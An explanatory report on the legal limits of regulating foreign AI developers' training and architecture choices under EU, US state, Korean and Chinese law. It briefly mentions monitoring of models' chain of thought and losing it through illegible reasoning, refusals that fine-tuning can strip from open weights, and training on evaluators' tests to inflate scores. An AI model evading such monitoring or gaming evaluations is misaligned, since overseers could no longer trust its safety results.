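# Limits of extraterritorial regulation of AI development choices

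## What does it mean to regulate AI development in another country?

Extraterritorial regulation is the use of one state's law to govern people, property or events beyond its borders. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, describes it as a competence to "make, apply and enforce rules of conduct" outside the state's territory. For artificial intelligence, the question is whether a government can change how a company in another country builds its models. The company's development choices are the data a model learns from, its architecture (the structure of the network and how information flows through it), the amount of computing used, the training methods, and when to start or stop training.

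A rule on how doctors in Lyon may use a chatbot is ordinary domestic law, even if a San Francisco company made the chatbot. But a rule on which books that company may train it on regulates work done abroad, most of which ends before anyone in Lyon sees the product.

The problem exists because most governments that want a say over advanced models have few developers of their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to the United Kingdom, France and Canada. The figures are rough because the research group Epoch AI picks the listed models by hand, and a model with authors in two countries counts twice. But the concentration is clear, and three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) together account for 42 models.

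The EU has the most at stake in this question. It has a detailed statute, the AI Act, and its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products) took effect on 2 August 2026. But most of the companies that build the leading models have their headquarters outside the EU. South Korea has its own industry but also uses foreign models, and the UK's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), so a country other than the US or China that switched from one of these models to its closest substitute would still be using a foreign model.

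### How developers build a model

Olmo 3, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published details that large companies keep private. The institute began with data, as all developers do, collecting text, filtering it, removing duplicates and choosing the mixture. It also chose the architecture and set a budget for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Nearly everything is still easy to change at this stage because the model does not exist yet.

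The next stage is pre-training, the long first run on very large data. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) after each batch of errors. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) puts this phase at about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter version, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The whole project took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

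That is a small model. A common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token) puts its main run at roughly 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The biggest developers therefore use roughly a hundred times as much computing on a run, and a choice they can reverse only by repeating the run is correspondingly more expensive to change.

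Data and architecture are both choices of this sort. Once a model has learned from a collection of books, no method reliably removes them from its parameters, and the sure remedy is to train again without them. Similarly, to test a different network design against Olmo 3, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) pre-trained a new 7-billion-parameter model, though it could reuse the later stages of the Olmo 3 recipe. The new design matched Olmo 3's prediction accuracy on web text after 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after 49% fewer. A law against the new design would have denied its builders that saving.

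Those later stages are post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Developers show the model example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reward it for answers that pass some check. Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training and 45 billion for post-training. Developers also expect to redo post-training. The Olmo team ran each stage several times with different settings, and after release continued the reward-based stage for 21 more days on 224 chips to produce an improved version. At the same $2 rate, the extra training would cost about $226,000, or 8% of the original bill.

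Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that fine-tuning of this kind modifies a model that already works, and that someone can do it without knowing how the original was built. A foreign rule about behaviour is therefore cheapest to satisfy at this stage. The cost gap may be closing, though, because developers have a reason to spend more on post-training now that capability gains increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

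In internal deployment, a developer uses a finished model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, without releasing it to outsiders. The company can later switch the model off, but it can't as easily undo what the model has already contributed to, such as the software or training data for its successor.

Release is the last step, and its form determines how reversible it is. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, a connection that lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's own computers. The developer can retrain such a model, put filters around it or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights (the file of learned parameters), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers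 increasingly spread safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after release. Much of what users experience as the model's caution therefore comes from parts that the developer can change quickly.

### Rules about products and rules about how they are made

Food law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A limit on pesticide residues is a product rule, meaning a rule about what someone sells. An inspector can check compliance by sending a sample of imported beans to a laboratory, without knowing anything about the farm. The EU already bars imports that exceed its residue limits for some pesticides its own farmers may not use, according to Business Recorder's *EU eyes stricter food import rules in agriculture policy review*.

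A rule on how farmers keep hens is a process rule, which concerns how the seller made the product. A laboratory test of the egg can't reliably show whether the hen had room to move. Trade lawyers call such practices "non-product-related processes and production methods", which IISD's *PPMs Are Back* defines as methods that may affect the environment, health or animal welfare but have no direct link to the product's physical characteristics.

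All food imported into the EU must meet its standards for end products, but its requirements on production usually apply only to European farms, according to the European Commission's *Application of EU health and environmental standards* (2022). This has affected the egg trade. *EU Egg Imports* (2026), by the campaign group Animal Policy International, estimates that about nine in ten eggs and egg products entering the EU come from caged hens, and that the value of egg imports rose from around €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025. The European Commission said in a 2026 speech that it intends to phase out cages for laying hens and, in the same revision of its rules, introduce equivalent welfare requirements for imports.

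Process rules can apply across borders, but they need some substitute for the laboratory test. For its slaughter rules, the EU relies on attestation by the exporting country's authorities. Countries that export meat to the EU must apply welfare standards at slaughter at least equivalent to the EU's. Their authorities attest to this in the export certificate, and the European Commission assesses during its hygiene audits whether they are able to do so. No trading partner has ever challenged the arrangement, but it works only if the exporting government is willing to vouch for its own slaughterhouses.

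Both kinds of rule have counterparts in AI. A requirement that a model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent is a product rule, and a regulator can begin testing compliance with an ordinary account. A ban on training with pirated books is a process rule, as is a cap on training compute. Two models might answer all of a regulator's questions identically even though only one was trained on pirated books. The distinction is not always sharp, because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, which reveals part of how they were trained. Still, rules about most development choices are process rules.

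### Making a rule and enforcing it

In everyday use, "regulating" covers two powers that international law separates. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience to that law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that jurisdiction to prescribe requires only a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. A substantial effect at home can connect a state to conduct abroad, which is why competition authorities can pursue foreign cartels.

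Countries and blocs with large consumer markets can influence conduct abroad more easily by attaching conditions on that conduct to an event on their own territory, such as the import of a product. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, gives the example of EU data protection law, under which American technology companies that want European customers must handle data as the EU prescribes. The AI Act is similar. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, describes it as product-safety law that works by controlling access to the EU's single market, although some of its duties cover how developers built the model.

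Enforcement is much more limited. Since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, it has been settled that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Ryngaert counts the seizure of evidence and the inspection of facilities as enforcement. The EU may therefore lawfully require a Californian developer that sells in Europe to document its training run, but it may not send inspectors into a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees. Lawyers still dispute whether an order to hand over digital records from servers abroad breaks this rule. A regulator can certainly act on what lies within its own territory, such as a local subsidiary, its bank accounts and the right to sell there.

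Customary international law has no rule for ranking competing claims of jurisdiction, so an AI developer may face contradictory demands from two governments that are each entitled to make them. A state also can't use conditions on market access to regulate a company that trains a model abroad and uses it only internally, because the company has sold nothing in that state's market. The state would have to rely on a harder argument about effects or national security.

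Ryngaert reports that some critics also object to the technique itself, saying that rich economies use it to impose their preferences on poorer ones, though he finds less international protest than one might expect. With AI the usual roles are partly reversed, because the main targets are companies in the United States and China, whose governments have the means to retaliate.

### Four levels of intervention

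Rules on development differ in how much of the decision they take away from the developer. It helps to sort them into four levels.

| Level | What the regulator demands | Example | Where the developer can comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | A statement of what the developer chose | Publish a summary of the training data | On paper, provided that it kept records |
| Justify | A risk assessment that defends the choice | Show why a model with some dangerous ability is safe enough to release | In testing and documentation |
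| Alter the effects | Different behaviour from the trained model | Make the model refuse to help with pathogens | In post-training, or in filters around the model |
| Dictate or forbid | A particular choice, or its absence | Exclude a class of data, cap training compute, ban an architecture | Mostly before or during pre-training |

The EU already applies the first level to eggs by requiring table eggs to carry a label showing the production method. A ban on cages would be the fourth level.

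A higher level does not always have a larger effect. A developer that must list its data sources has a reason to drop any that might bring a lawsuit, so a disclosure rule can change the training set. At the third level, a model that post-training has taught to refuse a request may keep the ability to fulfill it, and if its weights are public, other people may be able to remove the refusal with further training.

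Costs rise sharply at the fourth level. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call it "early forking" when a company must change a fundamental feature early in development and then maintain two versions. If the EU regulated pre-training data, a company might have to pay for a second pre-training run to offer a separate European version. That expense is one reason to expect a Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, but it is equally a reason for a company to stay out of Europe.

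A regulator also has to know what to dictate. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models can target little except technical properties such as compute and size, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. Architecture looks like an even worse target, because the regulator would have to specify which architectures are dangerous, which is harder than stating a compute limit.

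### Three conditions for a rule to work abroad

For a rule at any of these levels to change a choice made in another country, the regulator must be able to see the choice, the developer must want something the regulator can withhold, and refusing to comply must have consequences. The slaughter rules meet all three conditions. Regulators can check slaughter practices through certificates and audits, exporters want European customers, and meat from a country that cannot give the attestation cannot be lawfully imported.

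Leading AI developers are a harder case. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. Outsiders can often estimate training compute from hardware and usage patterns, but they have no comparable way to reconstruct a list of data sources.

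Access to customers is the obvious thing to withhold, but it matters much more to a company with large European sales than to one that earns little there or gives its weights away. The third condition is separate because a regulator may be able to shut a model out and still hesitate to do so. Domestic hospitals, banks and software firms may depend on the model by then, and the ban would harm them too.

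## What do existing laws require of foreign developers' training and architecture?

Existing laws mostly require foreign developers to describe how they trained a model and to manage the risks it poses. They seldom specify how to build it, and the main exceptions concern training data. The EU, South Korea, China, California and New York all have rules that can apply to developers based elsewhere, but the rules differ in what triggers a duty and in how much discretion they give the company.

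### Which foreign developers the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. This rule is in Article 2(1), and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute, shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept it. The Act calls such a company the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission counts access through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app, so a company needs no office or server in Europe to be covered.

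The Act applies a broader test to AI systems than to models. Systems are the finished products that companies build around models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act covers a foreign company's system if someone uses its output in the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, it covers a model when the model is placed on the EU market. Suppose a company in Ohio ranks applicants for an employer in Paris, using a model whose developer keeps it off the EU market. The Act covers the Ohio company, but the use of the rankings in Paris does not by itself make the Act apply to the model's developer.

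Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU but doesn't directly affect training.

### What developers must document

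The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the consolidated text, sets out the baseline duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

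The technical documentation requirement covers the developer's choices in the most detail. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture and number of parameters, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. It also covers the training methods, the origin of the data and how the developer selected it, the computing used and the energy consumed. The provider must also explain its key design choices and the reasons for them, which goes slightly beyond disclosure. But the Act sets no standard for those reasons, so a developer could comply by describing any architecture and saying that it was the cheapest to train.

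Only the summary of training content is made public. The AI Office gets the technical documentation on request, and the companies that build on the model get a less detailed version.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to prepare either set of documents. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, the Act's strictest class.

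### The two compute thresholds

The AI Act uses training compute to decide which duties apply. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, since a model above it may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and one below it may still qualify. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

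The statute itself sets the threshold for systemic-risk models at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. By the earlier rough estimate, the largest Olmo 3 model used about 10^24 FLOP, which would make it a general-purpose model but not a systemic-risk one.

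Neither figure is a cap. A developer may exceed 10^25 FLOP without permission, but it then has more duties, so a company planning a training run just above that threshold has some reason to shrink it. This incentive is negligible for the largest developers, because their runs use many times that amount.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria based on capability.

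Compute also determines who is responsible after someone modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A European company that fine-tunes an American model ordinarily uses far less than that, so the American developer keeps the duties for the original model.

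### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These risks include those that stem from the model's development as well as from its sale and use, according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The text doesn't specify which mitigations the provider must choose.

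The Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, sets out these duties in detail and gives providers a way to show that they meet them. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty in return for meeting standards "far beyond current industry practices".

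The Code's Safety and Security chapter mentions training in many places, but only some of these passages create an obligation.

| Measure | What it covers | Status for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Light tests throughout the model's life, at points defined by, for example, training compute | Tests required; the developer chooses and justifies the points |
| 3.1 | Reviewing training data for signs of tampering | Optional, one of several suggested ways to gather information |
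| 3.5 | No training on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without their permission | Required |
| 4.2 | Continuing development only if the risks are acceptable | Required |
| 5.1 | Filtering and cleaning training data | Optional example of a safety mitigation |
| 5.1 | Fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests | Optional example of a safety mitigation |
| 7.1 and 10.1 | Describing the architecture, training method and data | Required |
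| 7.5 | Reporting changes that materially alter the risks | Required; new architectures and training techniques are examples |

Measure 3.5 is the only one that bars a developer from training on a particular kind of data, and the ban is very narrow. It protects the tests, because a model trained on the test questions may score well without being any safer.

Measure 4.2 looks much more intrusive. A signatory may proceed with development only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, which could in principle stop a training run in California. However, the signatory also writes the criteria. It defines tiers of risk, usually by what the model can do, explains why they are suitable, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The AI Office receives the whole framework unredacted,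 and later a report with a detailed justification for going ahead, so it can question the signatory's reasoning. But the Code does not list capabilities at which training must stop.

### How a duty to reduce risk can change a design

A developer that must reduce a risk can sometimes do so only by changing how it trains its model. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon. The other risks that signatories must assess are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. If tests show that a new model could guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus, for example, the developer may have to change the model's training.

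If the developer sells the model only through an API, it can train the model to refuse such requests and put filters around it without changing pre-training. But if it plans to publish the weights, users could leave out the filters and perhaps train away the refusals. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations that are robust enough to withstand such attacks, given how the developer releases the model. The developer might then have few options other than removing some virology papers from the data before pre-training or keeping the weights private, although the Code doesn't explicitly require either.

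The same could happen with architecture. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. A design that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers might be cheaper to run, but developers would lose that evidence. The Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of information that the AI Office needs to assess safeguards. A developer could still adopt the new design but would need another way to show that the risks were acceptable.

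This pressure is probably modest in most cases. A company will usually pick the cheapest mitigation that satisfies the AI Office, and for models served through an API that will tend to be in post-training or filters. The Code also encourages precise methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which makes removing all biology from the training data less attractive. The pressure on pre-training depends largely on whether the AI Office accepts weak justifications.

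### Rules in the AI Act that mention training directly

The AI Act regulates training data more directly for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 10, as amended in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers to build these systems on datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The law therefore dictates a development choice, though it covers the quality of the data and not its sources. The requirement will apply to uses such as hiring from December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028.

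The duty falls on the company that sells the hiring tool. If the tool contains another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs to comply. A customer may therefore ask a foreign developer about its data before a regulator does. It is less clear how far the quality criteria extend to the trillions of words used to pre-train a general-purpose model inside the tool.

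The July 2026 amendments also prohibit companies, since 2 December 2026, from placing on the EU market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible.

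Despite this wording, the second part of the ban is about what the system does. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the legislators' reasons, states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. It lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, alongside output filters and usage restrictions. An image model that has learned from nude photographs can stay on the market if its safeguards reliably prevent the banned output. A provider whose safeguards keep failing would have a strong reason to clean the data and retrain the model.

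### California and New York

California's main law on advanced models, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

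Those large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds to the danger, and how it secures unreleased weights. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller companies that train equally large models have lighter duties, such as issuing a short report at release and reporting serious safety incidents.

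Neither law sets out what a good framework must achieve, but developers must follow the frameworks they write. The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. If a company has promised to filter certain biology data before training, the promise becomes enforceable, though the company may change its framework as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Because companies that promise less have fewer obligations, cautious developers take on more legal risk than careless ones. A bill from May 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would address this by requiring the regulator to set minimum standards.

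An earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the legislature agreed to align it with California's law. The final text omits the prohibition.

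Under the final Act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that the statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and that the regulator can require additional information. The filing rule resembles a licensing requirement for training, but the provision does not list training plans among the required contents and contains no test for approving them.

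The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It therefore covers a Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently large model to New Yorkers, just as it covers a Californian one. SB 53 has no such clause, and its definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, so a court might have to decide how much connection with California a developer needs for the law to apply.

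California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary covers details such as the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no compute threshold, so it can apply to small foreign developers that SB 53 does not cover. Like the EU's public summary requirement, it leaves the choice of data to the developer.

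### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has the broadest territorial wording. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, whether or not the company places a product on that market. Large foreign companies with no Korean office must appoint a domestic agent, much like the EU's representative.

The Act's requirements are closer to those of the European and American laws. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and must have a way of handling safety incidents. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, must, as far as technically possible, be able to explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data. The Act does not prescribe an architecture, a dataset or a training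 method.

China's rules are the clearest example of a government regulating how developers train AI models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 explicitly covers pre-training and later training. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must also prevent discrimination when they design algorithms and select data.

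If a service produces illegal content, the measures require the provider to stop that content and correct the problem, and they list further training of the model as one way to do so. Since the measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values", that training may have to change the model's output about politics.

TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's information security standards committee, set numerical limits for some of these requirements. Before collecting data from a source, a developer should check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. A national standard on the same subject replaced it in November 2025. The 5% limit is far more specific than anything the EU requires for general-purpose models.

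The Chinese measures exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public in mainland China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots there, so China's training rules, the strictest in any of these jurisdictions, mainly bind Chinese developers and have had little opportunity to affect American training runs.

### The laws compared

Almost all the rules in these laws that dictate a development choice concern data. None caps training compute or forbids an architecture. This is understandable, because legislators can object to stolen, biased or illegal material without knowing how a model works.

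| Law | Trigger | Main duty affecting development | Level of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose model placed on the EU market | Document architecture and training; publish a summary of training content | Disclose |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic-risk model placed on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate risks | Justify and alter the effects |
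| EU AI Act, Article 10 (from December 2027) | High-risk AI system | Use training data that meets quality criteria | Dictate |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, ban on sexual images | AI system placed on the EU market | Prevent non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Alter the effects; forbid systems made for the purpose |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a risk framework | Disclose and justify |
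| California, AB 2013 | Generative AI publicly available to Californians | Publish a summary of training data | Disclose |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish and follow a risk framework; file a disclosure statement | Disclose and justify |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Effect on the Korean market or users; safety duty from 10^26 FLOP | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Justify and alter the effects |
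| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI service for the public in mainland China | Train on lawful data; improve its quality; correct illegal output | Dictate and alter the effects |

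## Do the rules apply before a model is released?

The AI Act's duties clearly apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about whether any of them apply earlier, and the EU's courts have not ruled on this. The timing matters because developers make their most expensive choices before release. If the duties apply only from release, the AI Office can object to those choices only when changing them would mean repeating a pre-training run.

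### The conflict in the text

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before the developer places them on the market or puts them into service. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use, either to a customer or for the company's own use in the EU. Recital 25, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the statute, confirms that the exclusion covers research aimed at a product. Under recital 97, the obligations for general-purpose models start "once" the model is on the market. On these passages alone, a pre-training run in Texas would be outside the Act even if the company planned to sell the model in Europe a month later.

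Other passages suggest an earlier start. Article 55 requires providers to manage systemic risks, including those from a model's development. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and continuing through all later development, deployment and use. The Commission repeated this position in September 2026, stating that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The Code of Practice also covers development before a model reaches the market. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a statute.

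The duty to notify is the clearest sign that at least part of the Act applies before a model is released. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or earlier if they learn that it will. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the two weeks as running from "discovery". Developers set a compute budget before pre-training starts, so they often know months before release whether a model will reach the threshold. A company that commits in January to a run of 10^26 FLOP, for a model it will sell in Europe in July, would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that commitment.

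A company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. These passages can therefore be reconciled if the duties apply only to models that reach the market but, for those models, also cover what the developer did beforehand. The developer would have to assess risks during training because it could not produce a credible assessment afterwards. This reading does not settle whether the AI Office may intervene during training. It also fits awkwardly with the early notification, because at that point the company has not placed the model on the market and may never do so.

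### Models that a company uses only internally

Many models are in use long before the public sees them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites a May 2026 finding by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies use these internal models for ordinary office work and, increasingly, for research on the next model. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no such clause, so Pistillo examines whether its general wording covers internal deployment.

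For AI systems, he finds four possible routes in Article 2(1). Each requires some connection with the EU, such as an American developer's office in Dublin.

| Route | What the wording covers | How it could apply to an American developer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1)(a), putting into service | Supplying a system "for own use in the Union" | It gives an internal coding agent to its Dublin staff | Unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union" |
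| 2(1)(a), placing on the market | First supply of a system for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity" | The Dublin staff use the agent in the company's business | Stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| 2(1)(b), deployers in the EU | Using a system from a location in the EU | The Dublin staff use the agent, wherever the company built it | Covers the company as a user, with different duties from those of a provider |
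| 2(1)(c), output used in the EU | Systems run abroad whose output someone uses in the EU | The agent runs in California, and the Dublin staff use its research results | Fails if no output reaches the EU |

The second route has more support than its wording suggests. The EU's deforestation regulation counts a company's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo still has doubts about this interpretation because it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The first route is simpler because the definition of putting into service already mentions a company's own use.

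### Models and systems

All four routes are about systems, and the rules for models are narrower. Article 2(1) applies to a general-purpose model only when someone places it on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act could therefore cover the coding agent in Dublin without covering the model inside it. The developer would then have few duties, because the heaviest rules for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and the duty to manage systemic risks applies to model providers.

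Pistillo's answer relies on another sentence in recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when the developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. A model needs an interface, tools, and access to code and computing to be useful for research, and a model with those additions is a system. If Pistillo reads the recital correctly, most internal use in the EU would bring the model under the Act as well. He adds that the opposite result would be strange, because the Act would cover internal systems built on simple models but not those built on the most capable ones. He concedes, however, that this result might be consistent with the Act's generally lighter duties for models.

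This is the most persuasive route for models, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depends on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't override them, so a developer could argue that lawmakers deliberately wrote Article 2(1) to exclude models that a company only puts into service.

The second weakness is an exemption in the same recital. The obligations for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would qualify, but one that writes a large share of the code for the company's next commercial model would be much harder to call inessential. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it would probably be central to a developer's defence.

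### The two research exceptions

Even if the Act generally covers internal deployment, two exceptions might exclude it. Article 2(8) exempts research on a model before anyone uses it. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". A company whose internal model does only AI research might try to rely on Article 2(6).

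Pistillo thinks that few models would qualify for the research exemption. The words "specifically" and "sole" rule out a general model that also has other uses, and under recital 25 the Act still covers any other system used for research. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, though the Act defines neither.

Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, for definitions of scientific and product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means developing products or improving how a company makes them, and it can take place at full industrial scale. This suggests classifying AI research by its scale and purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw, to study whether safety methods can detect it, would be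 scientific. Using a model to improve the efficiency of the chips that train the next commercial model would be product-oriented, and the exception would not cover it.

Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is still used for science, so scale alone is a poor test. In the EU's data protection law, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, with no limit on size. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a study of how a model works internally may later help the company build a better one. A developer could use these points to argue for a wider exception, but the words "sole purpose" would weaken that argument for a model the developer also uses for ordinary programming.

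On Pistillo's reading, the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the company puts the model into use, whether internally or for customers. It isn't clear which earlier activities are exempt, since planning, pre-training and post-training all come before use. Development and use can also overlap. Anthropic has reported that it gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training. A court would have to decide whether the first internal version ended the exclusion for the whole model or only for that version.

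### Three cases

Suppose an American company is pre-training a model above 10^25 FLOP in Texas and plans to release it in Europe in six months. Nobody is using the model yet, so none of Pistillo's routes applies, and Article 2(8) appears to exclude the work. But the company must notify the Commission once it knows that the run will pass the threshold, and in the Commission's view it must already be assessing systemic risks. If the release goes ahead, the two readings differ mainly in timing, because the AI Office can then ask how the company assessed the risks during training. The difference is larger if the company cancels the European release, because on the narrow reading it never becomes the provider of that model and the AI Office has nothing to examine.

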